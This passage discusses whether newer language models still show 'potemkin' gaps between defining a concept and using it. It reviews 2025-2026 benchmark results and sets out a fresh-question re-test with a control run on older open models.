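The models in the 2025 study are several generations old, and newer ones have clearly improved on some related tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini, a small model, solved 73% of a set of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size without help. Gemini 3 Pro predicted the output of short programs almost perfectly when their inputs changed, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost as well when a problem contained a truly irrelevant statement as when it didn't.

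Other gaps remained in 2026. GPT-5.2 did much worse on the same programs, and GPT-5.1, with reasoning switched off, was much worse at listing acceptable answers than at judging them. Utsho and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and found that performance again fell sharply as the puzzles grew. None of these studies tests whether a model that defines a concept correctly can also use it, so none gives a current potemkin rate.

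AI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics don't settle the question either. A breakthrough may need only one success among many attempts, as long as someone can check the result, while a potemkin rate measures how often a model fails at ordinary tasks. A model could therefore prove a difficult theorem and still misjudge one haiku in ten.

An evaluator can check this directly by repeating the test with new examples, since the original ones have been public since 2025 and may be in newer models' training data. Ten new yes-or-no questions on each of the 32 concepts would give 320 answers per model. If a current model got 5% of them wrong, its true error rate would probably be between 3% and 8%, though the range would be somewhat wider if errors cluster by concept. The seven older models got about 27.5% wrong on the original questions. The evaluator should also test one of the older models on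 the new questions to check that they aren't easier than the originals. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 are good choices because anyone can still download them.
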